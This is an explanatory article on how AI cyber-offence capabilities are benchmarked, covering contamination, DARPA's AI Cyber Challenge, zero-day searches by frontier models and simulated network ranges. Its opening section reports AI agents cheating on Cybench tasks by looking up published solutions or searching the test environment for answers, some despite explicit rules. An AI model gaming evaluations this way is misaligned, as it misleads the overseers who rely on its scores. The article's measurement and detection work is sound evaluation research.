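Fixing the grader doesn't stop an agent from finding a published solution. CVE-Bench's own attacks are private, according to Steel.dev, but some are based on public proofs of concept that an agent with internet access might find. Using recent CVEs protects against contamination but doesn't prevent such searches, since an agent can look up a vulnerability published yesterday.

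*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on another benchmark, Cybench, whose tasks come from public security contests where the goal is to obtain a hidden piece of text. The study ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty tasks, with web access and one attempt per task. It counted a run as cheating if the agent looked for a published solution or searched the test environment for the answer.

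Each model did the tasks under three conditions: with no instructions about cheating, with a short rule against it, and with a detailed rule that threatened automatic failure.

| Instructions | Runs with attempted cheating | Tasks passed | Passed without cheating | Passed with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Short rule | 18.6% | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Detailed rule | 8.5% | 185 | 174 | 11 |

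The second row covers 21 models because one model stopped almost immediately under the short rule. Without instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. An earlier audit of Cybench found a share of 3.4 percent. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their broader definition of cheating and partly to the lack of any rule against it in their first condition.

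"Cheating" is a harsh word for the first condition, where the models had a search tool and nobody had told them not to use it, but the passes are still poor evidence of skill. The word fits better under the detailed rule, where eight models still had at least one pass that involved cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the *solve rate*, which counts only passes without cheating. Without instructions, the pass rate averaged 41.5 percent and the solve rate averaged 26.1 percent. They treat the difference as inflation, but their other results suggest that the solve rate was too low, since an agent that looks up an answer may also have been able to work it out.

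Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, but only 8 without cheating. With the short rule, it passed 20 and cheated on none. Its first solve rate therefore reflected how often it avoided cheating, and greatly understated its ability. Across all models, the solve rate rose to about 36 percent under the short rule and 34 percent under the detailed one. These figures are probably better estimates of ability than 26.1 or 41.5 percent.

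The results for individual models are less certain, since each had only one attempt at 23 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model, did much of the auditing. Automatic searches and human reviewers checked its verdicts, but Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure its accuracy separately beforehand.

The 37.1 percent figure doesn't apply directly to CVE-Bench. In a contest task, an agent may find the hidden text itself and submit it, whereas an agent in CVE-Bench still has to make the attack work on the target application, even with a published solution to follow.

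Whether looking up public reports about a CVE should count against an agent depends on the purpose of the test. Real attackers can read those reports too, so an agent that uses them to exploit the CVE poses a risk to anyone who hasn't installed the patch. But the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do against a vulnerability that nobody has written about, which the "zero-day" setting is meant to simulate.

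Switching off internet access is the most direct way to separate the two, and Fan and colleagues did so for their CVE-Bench runs. An agent can still search the test environment, however. To detect this, Abdelnabi and colleagues propose hiding random marker values in places that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a marker turns up in the agent's work, the testers know that it looked there.

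Another solution is to use vulnerabilities with no published answer. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) injected new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects and asked agents to find and repair them without internet access. The benchmark has 250 tasks, 150 of them still private, and its graders reject the published fix for each project's original CVE.

In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, repaired 67.2 percent of the public tasks and 67.0 percent of the private ones in a single attempt. Across all 11 models, the average gap between the two sets was 2.7 points. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely explanation.

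## The AI Cyber Challenge, new bugs written by hand to avoid memorized answers

A newly written bug can't be in the training data of an existing model. DARPA, the US defence research agency, relied on this in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that had to find and repair bugs in open-source software without human help, and experts wrote most of the bugs by hand for the contest. Together, the seven finalist systems found 54 of the 63 injected bugs. Once the organizers publish such bugs, however, later models can learn them.

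### From specially written programs to real ones

DARPA's earlier contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, supplied the hand-written bugs that Geng and colleagues compared with LAVA-M's. In it, automated systems attacked one another's small, specially written programs and defended their own, on an operating system made for the contest. The contest predated large language models.

AIxCC gave competing systems the source code of real open-source projects and had them repair software instead of attacking opponents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, puts the total prize money at $30.5 million. The semifinal in August 2024 used five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 of the injected bugs and patched 15. Seven of 42 teams went on to the final.

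The scored round of the final began in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and no team could intervene in its system once the round started. Cen Zhang, Younggi Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in another paper titled *SoK*. The group has organizers and members of several finalist teams, including the winner.

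The final had 48 scored challenges based on 24 projects, from a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code to the network analyser Wireshark with 4.9 million. The 63 injected bugs, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, covered 34 types of weakness.

In 16 challenges, the systems had to search a whole project. In the other 32, they also received a recent change to the code and had to find bugs that the change had introduced or exposed. These 32 challenges contained 30 of the 63 bugs, in changes of 163 to 1,407 lines, so the systems had a strong hint about where to look for almost half the bugs.

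Some challenges contained no injected bug and served only as places to find zero-days. The paper's text gives their number as eight, but its detailed list has 12.

### Why the organizers didn't reuse old CVEs

Most of the injected bugs were new but modelled on past vulnerabilities, which kept the answers out of the models' training data. A few were real bugs that the organizers had come across while preparing the contest or that OSS-Fuzz had found but nobody had reported.

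The organizers may have reused a real bug in at least one challenge instead of writing a new one. The Log4j challenge uses code from July 2013, and its bug lets an attacker insert expressions that the program then evaluates. This matches Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability introduced into Log4j in 2013 and made public in 2021. If the bug is Log4Shell, the models had probably seen many descriptions of it in training.

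Another weakness of adding a new bug to a well-known program is that anyone with the public version can compare the two versions and see what the organizers changed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) therefore warned that teams would probably be disqualified for making this comparison or for looking for signs that the organizers had written the code. It also banned models built as lookup tables from projects to vulnerabilities. These rules could stop a team from comparing the code, but they could not stop a model from recognizing the changes. FixReverter's bugs share this weakness.

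The changes could be very noticeable. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, examined the six bugs injected into his project. Three were in handlers for network protocols that the organizers had made up, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl". Another was in new code for reading a header that curl normally has no reason to read. Stenberg thought the bugs were straightforward and not well hidden, and suspected many current tools could find them. He had looked only at curl and acknowledged that the other projects might have had harder bugs.

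Someone told Stenberg that the general idea had been to put old CVEs back into the code, and he didn't know why the organizers hadn't done so for curl. They probably wanted to avoid contamination. Magma's restored bugs are more realistic than an invented protocol, but their fixes are public. The organizers gave up some realism to get bugs that could not have been in any model's training data.

### What counted as proof

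To prove a bug, a system had to submit an input that reliably crashed the program when passed through a *harness*, a small test program that feeds data to the project's code. The crash had to come from the project, not the harness, but a sanitizer didn't have to report it.

Any reproducible crash of this kind earned points, whether or not the organizers had planted the bug. The organizers completed the final list of bugs only after the round, by combining the bugs they had planted with those the systems had proved.

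A patch had to build and pass the project's tests, including some that the organizers had written and could withhold from the teams. Every input known to trigger the bug, including those from the organizers and rival teams, also had to stop triggering it once the patch was applied. In the semifinal, a team could patch only bugs that it had itself proved to exist, so a system that was good at repair but poor at search had little chance to demonstrate its repair ability. The organizers dropped this condition for the final.

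Even these checks can pass a bad patch. Cen Zhang and colleagues ran two stand-alone repair agents on the contest's bugs and reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check. They rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others put an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes the winning team's repair software, reports that the organizers also checked the patches by hand after the contest.

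### How speed and accuracy affected the score

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The value fell steadily to half by the deadline, which was 12 hours for a whole project and 6 hours for a recent change:

points = full value × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

If a system submits a proof and a matching patch 3 hours into a 12-hour challenge, the factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, so the proof earns 1.75 points and the patch 5.25. If the system also states correctly that the two belong together, it earns a bonus of half their sum, or 3.5 points, for a total of 10.5. If it pairs a proof with a patch that doesn't fix that bug, it loses points instead.

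The organizers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team lost almost none of its points at 90 percent accuracy and about 6 percent of them at 50 percent accuracy. At 10 percent, it would have lost about two thirds. The formula discouraged mass guessing but still left room for many errors.

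The systems could also judge whether each of 13 bug reports was correct, for up to 1 point per report. This tested whether they could recognize false alarms. Eight of the reports were correct, so a system that accepted all 13 would have got 8 right. Cen Zhang and colleagues give results on the full set for two teams, one of which got 10 right and the other 9. With only 13 reports, these scores are little evidence that either team's system could tell good reports from bad ones.

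### What the seven systems found

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 injected bugs (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). DARPA first announced a total of 70 bugs, which would have made these shares 77 and 61 percent. The 68 percent is a share of all 63 bugs, although DARPA describes it as a share of the bugs found. The systems patched 80 percent as many bugs as they found.

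In the semifinal, the systems found 37 percent of the bugs and patched 25 percent. The systems had certainly improved by the final, but the two rounds also used different bugs, and the organizers restricted the systems much more tightly in the semifinal. The increase therefore can't be taken as a measure of one year's progress in AI.

The 86 percent is also a combined result. The table gives each team's results. The bug and patch counts are derived from the published accuracy rates and include both real and injected bugs.

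| Team | Final score | Bugs proved | Patches accepted | Points from correct pairings | Points lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 136.2 | 0.4 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 65.1 | 0.6 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 49.8 | 16.3 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 26.4 | 13.5 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 25.3 | 0.1 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
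| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Even if all 43 of Team Atlanta's bugs were injected ones, the best single system found at most 68 percent of the set.

Ordinary fuzzers could have found roughly half of the 63 bugs. As a baseline, Cen Zhang and colleagues ran several fuzzers in parallel without any AI, and the finalists' systems found 22 bugs that this baseline missed. The organizers deliberately made the bugs in some challenges easy to find because they wanted to test repair and the handling of duplicates. Of the 22 harder bugs, 15 were in challenges that pointed to a recent change. The language models were most useful for inputs in complicated formats and for conditions that a fuzzer is unlikely to satisfy by chance.

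The systems also found real bugs. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches. Cen Zhang and colleagues later listed 25, with 12 patched. Only 2 of the 25 came from challenges without an injected bug. Another 13 were in two Java libraries for office documents and PDF files, where the systems were already looking for injected bugs. Reserving some challenges for zero-days therefore added little, perhaps because many of those projects had few bugs that were easy to find.

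### The bugs that nobody found

No system found the other nine injected bugs. At least four were in PDFBox, the Java library for PDF files, where a single harness led to six bugs that made the program hang or run out of memory. Hangs look alike, so the systems had trouble telling one from another. An easily triggered hang also kept them from reaching deeper bugs. ARVO reports the same problem from putting many old bugs into one version of Ghostscript. A system could have patched the first bug and continued, but none tried. The systems missed these bugs partly because of how the organizers arranged them, so the misses are weak evidence that the bugs were too hard.

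The two unfound bugs in curl are more surprising. Both are *null-pointer errors*, in which a program tries to use a memory address that was never set. Stenberg's post and the paper each list three such errors in curl, and Stenberg places all three in the made-up protocols. All seven systems therefore missed two of the three bugs that looked so crude to Stenberg, curl's lead developer.

Stenberg was judging how easy the bugs were to spot, and a person or a tool reading the code can point to the faulty line immediately. To score in the contest, however, a system had to build an input that reached the line, and in these two cases the input first went through encryption or similar calculations. The language models kept getting the calculations wrong, and Cen Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models need separate tools to check such work. A test that accepted a correct description of the bug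 might have given a much higher score for the same code, but someone would have had to judge the descriptions.

### Why the winner scored almost twice as much

Team Atlanta finished 173.4 points ahead of Trail of Bits. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams to stability, meaning whether a system kept running for the whole 143 hours. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the round. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first, but their scores stopped rising after the third and fourth phases.

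The likely cause was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase, whose compiled files were large enough to fill a system's disks. Lacrosse had submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single bug before its main computer ran out of memory and the system stopped working. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a software fault in its system. It finished sixth, although it had proved 41 bugs, two fewer than the winner.

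These explanations are partly guesswork, because the teams chose which records to send to the organizers. Team Atlanta's system had faults too, and failed on every challenge based on POI, the Java library for office documents. The paper gives no figure for how much of the lead was due to stability. In the published scores, proofs account for 27.2 points of the 173.4-point lead, patches for 70.1, pairings for 71.1 and judgements of bug reports for 5.0. A correct pairing mostly gives more points for a proof and a patch that have already scored, so the scoring rules also enlarged the lead.

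The scores exaggerate Team Atlanta's lead in finding bugs. Its score was nearly twice the runner-up's, but its system proved about one and a half times as many bugs, and part of that difference arose because the runner-up's system stopped scoring. Accuracy also affected the ranking. Theori would have come second without its penalty, but the organizers accepted only 20 of its 63 counted patches.

Separate tests support the view that the score understates what the techniques could do. The two stand-alone repair agents patched nine bugs that none of the finalists' systems had patched. In one Wireshark challenge, Team Atlanta's own repair agent could fix the bug in a laboratory run, but during the contest, building the program took up most of the agent's 30 minutes. The score should reflect this failure for someone who wants to run such a system unattended, but the laboratory result is more relevant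 to a government asking what a patient attacker could do with a model.

Smaller faults also led some systems to discard bugs they had effectively found. One bug crashed the program only on the second run with the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran it once, saw no crash, and threw the proof away. In another project, five bugs were in the same function and differed only by line number, so some systems discarded four as duplicates.

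Cen Zhang and colleagues recommend that organizers of future contests enter their own baseline systems, so that they can tell which bugs are hard and which systems broke down. They also recommend recording each system's intermediate steps for later analysis. They found that three unscored rehearsal rounds exposed many faults before the final, and that building the challenges on OSS-Fuzz saved much of the work that each project had required in the semifinal.

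Repeating the final would still be expensive. The seven teams spent about $355,000 on computing and language models during the scored round, not including the cost of the experts who wrote the bugs.

### What happens once the bugs are public

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* at the awards ceremony scheduled the release of the final's challenges and data for October 2025, provided that maintainers were told about the real bugs first. Publication lets other researchers check the results and reuse the bugs, but it also leaves them no better protected from contamination than CVEs. Experts would have to write new bugs to replace them.

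Kim and colleagues' repair software fixed 84 of 92 vulnerabilities (91 percent) from a benchmark based on AIxCC. In the contest's final, it had fixed 31 of the 43 bugs that Team Atlanta's system found (72 percent). The conditions differed too much to tell how much familiarity with the material contributed to the higher rate.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute had earlier reused 14 injected bugs from the semifinal's version of Nginx. In *HonestCyberEval*, they asked language models to write an input that triggered each one. The models received the harness, the files containing the bug and the type of error that the sanitizer should report. The other bugs had been repaired so they wouldn't interfere. A model had up to 15 attempts per bug and could see the result of its last input.

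| Model | Version from | Bugs triggered, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 13 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 10 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 5 |

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the bugs were too recent to be in the models' training data. This is convincing for o1-preview, which had the best score and which OpenAI released a month after the semifinal. It is less convincing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out six months after it. They updated the paper with models from 2025 but kept the same bugs.

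The set was also close to saturation from the start, and 14 bugs are too few for a precise score. o1-preview succeeded on 13 of them, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 66 to almost 100 percent.

A high score shows less than it would in the contest, because the models didn't have to search for the bug. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) considers HonestCyberEval less realistic than CyberGym for this reason, but cheap to run and informative when a model fails. A model that can't trigger a bug in a file it was given is unlikely to do so when it has to find the file first. That made the test a reasonable first check for the weaker models of 2024, but it is much less useful for models that are expected to pass.

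## Mythos Preview and the Zero Energy network, tests without a list of known bugs

A bug that nobody has found can't have a write-up in any model's training data. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore tested Claude Mythos Preview, which was close to the maximum on most of the company's cyber benchmarks, by having it search current software for zero-days. The model reported thousands of serious ones, but nobody knows how many it missed. That December the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed.

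### How Anthropic confirmed the bugs

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave two reasons for switching to zero-days. Mythos Preview had mostly saturated the existing benchmarks, and when a model reproduces a known vulnerability, it can be hard to tell whether it worked out the answer or remembered it. They argued that a zero-day has to be a genuine discovery. Finding one also lets the maintainers fix it.

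The argument about memory has a small gap, because a bug can remain in the newest version of a program after its details become public. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 such bugs while building ARVO. The details of such bugs could be in a model's training data, so someone has to search public bug reports before calling a bug the model finds a zero-day.

In a typical search, an agent ran in a container without internet access. It was given the program, its source code and a short prompt to find a vulnerability. To keep hundreds of agents from finding the same bug, Carlini and colleagues gave each one a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain serious bugs. Each agent reported either no bug or a bug with a proof of concept. Another agent then judged whether the bug was real and important.

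The searches concentrated on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all were real. But a sanitizer only establishes that a memory error occurred. *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark paper from Irregular, a company that tests AI models, points out that the faulty code may not run when people use the software, or an attacker's input may never reach it.

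Anthropic therefore hired security professionals to check reports by hand before sending them to maintainers, starting with the most severe. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of 198 reports and were within one level on 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if the remaining findings were similar, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. That is a large extrapolation from 198 reports, which were probably not a random sample because the reviewers received the worst bugs first.

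Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic published *hashes* of some of its undisclosed reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the report from it, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and see whether the text has changed. Anthropic promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the maintainers of the vulnerability.

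A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the report in April and didn't rewrite it later, but not that the bug is real, and it gives no information about unsuccessful searches. The 135 days start only when Anthropic contacts the maintainers, so a bug still waiting for human review has no fixed release date.

### What a search for zero-days can't measure

Mythos Preview found several dozen bugs in the operating system OpenBSD, including one that had been there for 27 years. That is impressive because OpenBSD is known for its security, but we can't calculate a detection rate without knowing the total number of bugs in the system.

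Two independent searches can give a rough idea of the total. In the search for zero-days that accompanied CyberGym, GPT-5 found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 7, with four in common. GPT-5 had thus found four of GPT-4.1's seven. If it found the same share of all the bugs within reach, the total would be

22 × 7 / 4 ≈ 38

The two models together found 25 bugs, so about 13 would remain unfound. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, but both models will tend to find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate is also very imprecise because the models found only four bugs in common.

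Costs are hard to compare too. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Their thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. These figures don't include the cost of the reviewers, and they expected that they might eventually have to relax the rule that a person checks every report.

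Once the maintainers fix the bugs, nobody can repeat the search under the same conditions. A later model would be tested on a different version of the software, the version divergence that Magma was built to avoid. Going back to the old version restores the bugs, but by then their details may be public, which would make it a test of known vulnerabilities. Irregular adds that results depend on the researchers' choice of software, the tools they provide, and luck, and concludes that a hunt for zero-days is not a benchmark.

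In a more comparable test of its own, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 or 2 in about 250 to 275 cases, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, while neither of the other models got beyond level 3.

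Because the programs and the number of runs were the same, this is better evidence of improvement than a list of striking finds. But the test counts crashes, and with an average of seven entry points per project, several crashes may have the same cause. It also doesn't measure how many of the other 6,400 or so entry points led to a bug that the model missed.

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described the zero-day searches as qualitative in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* and said that they would ideally have precise, quantitative benchmarks. In April, no public benchmark for developing attacks was difficult enough for Mythos Preview.

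### What outside evidence could confirm

Because Anthropic had an interest in making its new model look important, the research group Epoch AI looked for independent support in June 2026. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

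These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at this as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement: some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used nearly saturated benchmarks, where a better model had little room to score higher.

To combine the benchmarks, Epoch AI also had to estimate the maximum attainable score on some of them. It chose 95 percent for CyberGym because about 5 percent of the descriptions seemed too vague, but suspected that even this was too high. It chose 65 percent for ExploitGym because the benchmark's creators thought that only 60 to 70 percent of the bugs could lead to the required result. The maximum score can therefore be uncertain even when a benchmark has a complete list of bugs.

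Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding bugs, so it looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations. That number was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. The increase coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models. An older model might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent as much on running it.

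The curl codebase was a harder test because its developers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that it found bugs better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took the result as a sign that AI had already become very good at finding vulnerabilities.

That may be right, but the result doesn't show that the older tools were as good as Mythos Preview. If curl's developers had already fixed the bugs those tools could find, even a much better model might find only one. A fairer comparison would give the older tools and Mythos Preview the same early version of curl and the same budget. The four false reports also suggest that Anthropic's clean record on bugs confirmed by a sanitizer doesn't extend to everything the model reports.

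Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing attacks, but that its advantage in finding bugs on a fixed budget was uncertain. In practice, its main advantages in finding bugs may be that it makes fewer false reports and better judges which bugs are serious.

### FrontierCyber, a repeatable search on real systems

Irregular tried to combine the realism of a zero-day search with the fixed conditions of a benchmark. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the company works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, and released its benchmark in late June 2026. Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if customers believe the older tests are no longer good enough.

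FrontierCyber uses real phones, databases, browsers and other systems with no planted bugs. Each challenge sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and specifies the agent's starting access, tools and budget. The agent can reach the goal in any way it finds. It proves success by obtaining a hidden value that the system reveals only once the goal is achieved, so the grader needs no list of bugs. Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If that name appears in the work of an agent that should have no access to the list of apps, the agent has probably found a flaw.

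Irregular saves the challenges, software versions and scoring rules as a *snapshot*, so that two models can face the same systems. But the company warns against comparing a run from June with one from September, because someone may have published one of the vulnerabilities in between, which would make the challenge easier.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for two OpenAI models on the same snapshot of 226 challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 percent) and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). Irregular had predicted each challenge's difficulty beforehand:

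| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly better, but the difficulty predictions look poor. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular says that any single prediction can be wrong and that only the whole set gives a reliable picture. But the averages for whole groups are out of order here, so the labels are difficult to use for judging a model's level of ability.

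The zeros in the last row are also ambiguous. The makers of a planted bug know that a solution exists, but an elite challenge may have none, so failing it doesn't necessarily show limited ability. Some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known vulnerability, so the total of 86 isn't a count of zero-days. GPT-6 Astra did find several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and Irregular is reporting them to the developers.

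### Zero Energy and the institute's earlier networks

The AI Security Institute's *cyber ranges* are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into without human help. Its earlier ranges had a deliberately weak path through the network. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, poorly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

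Because the institute designed the path, it could give partial credit to an agent that got stuck. Epoch AI's index uses the average number of steps completed on these ranges, so a model that completes half the steps scores higher than one that completes none.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

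Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose makers had considered likely threats and had its security design reviewed. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Nobody planted an attack route, so any way of compromising the network counted as success.

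| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected the range to last much longer.

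Zero Energy was saturated for the strongest models the first time the institute used it. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and about 40 percent of the money that the other did. A future model could therefore still show an improvement by breaking in faster or more cheaply.

The Astra models' successes proved that the network was vulnerable, at least under the conditions of the test. The network had no planted route, so the institute could not know beforehand whether there was a way in. If it had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the failures could have meant either that the model lacked the skill or that the task was impossible.

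Those conditions favoured the attacker. The AI Security Institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A defender who noticed the intrusion might have stopped it long before the end of the median 15-hour run.

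The setup error affects the ground truth as well as the score, because a break-in from the mistaken starting point doesn't by itself prove that there was a way in from the intended one. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error alone wasn't enough to make the network easy to break into. If the institute corrects the mistake before testing other companies' models, as it plans to do, the new results won't be directly comparable with these.

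The institute can at least reset the network and give every model the same conditions, which nobody can do with public software that keeps changing. That advantage will last only while the details of successful attacks stay out of later models' training data.

### Larger budgets raise the scores

A failed attempt shows only that a model didn't succeed before it ran out of time or money. In the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular each tested models from November 2025 and earlier with much larger budgets than usual. The institute allowed 50 million *tokens*, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps.

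Recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the usual ones. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks were first solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. In the institute's example, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the next five points would require another 50 million tokens.

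An average run at the institute's limit cost only about $10, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each. To judge whether a larger budget is worthwhile, Irregular proposed measuring

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If two of ten $10 attempts succeed, each success costs $50. A very small budget per attempt raises this cost because almost every attempt fails. A very large budget can also raise it, because agents keep spending after they have made a fatal mistake.

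Old scores may therefore understate what a model can do. CyberGym's first experiments allowed agents only 100 steps, so part of the later rise in scores may have come from longer runs. The step limit probably held those early models back less than it would have held back newer ones, because older models gained less from extra budget. The institute's samples were too small for precise success rates, and it could not fully separate the models' abilities from the effects of the agent software.

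Scores on the ranges also depend on the budget. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so 6 successes in 10 attempts was not the best it could do on The Last Ones. A company searching for zero-days can nearly always find more by spending more, so the number of bugs found is a poor measure of a model unless the budget is published with it.

### Why known vulnerabilities are still useful

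Attackers don't need zero-days when many computers lack the latest patches. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a large share of real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are public but not yet patched everywhere. Giving a model the fix and asking for a working attack is a realistic test of this danger.

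Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested models on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the core of Windows. Each model had three attempts to trigger each bug, and three at each attack it went on to try. The public models ran without their developers' usual safeguards.

| Model | Firefox bugs triggered (of 18) | Firefox working attacks | Windows bugs triggered (of 21) | Windows working attacks |
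|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

The Windows attacks cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Unlike the April search, this test has a known number of bugs, so we can see that Mythos Preview failed to trigger three of the 21. Anthropic had turned to zero-days because models may remember known bugs from training. This test largely avoids that problem, since the Windows vulnerabilities date from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested. Recent known vulnerabilities can therefore provide a detection rate and, for current models, reasonable protection against contamination.

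Known bugs also allow repeated trials. Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox bug. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the bugs on every attempt, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Counting zero-days across a large collection of software could not measure reliability this way.

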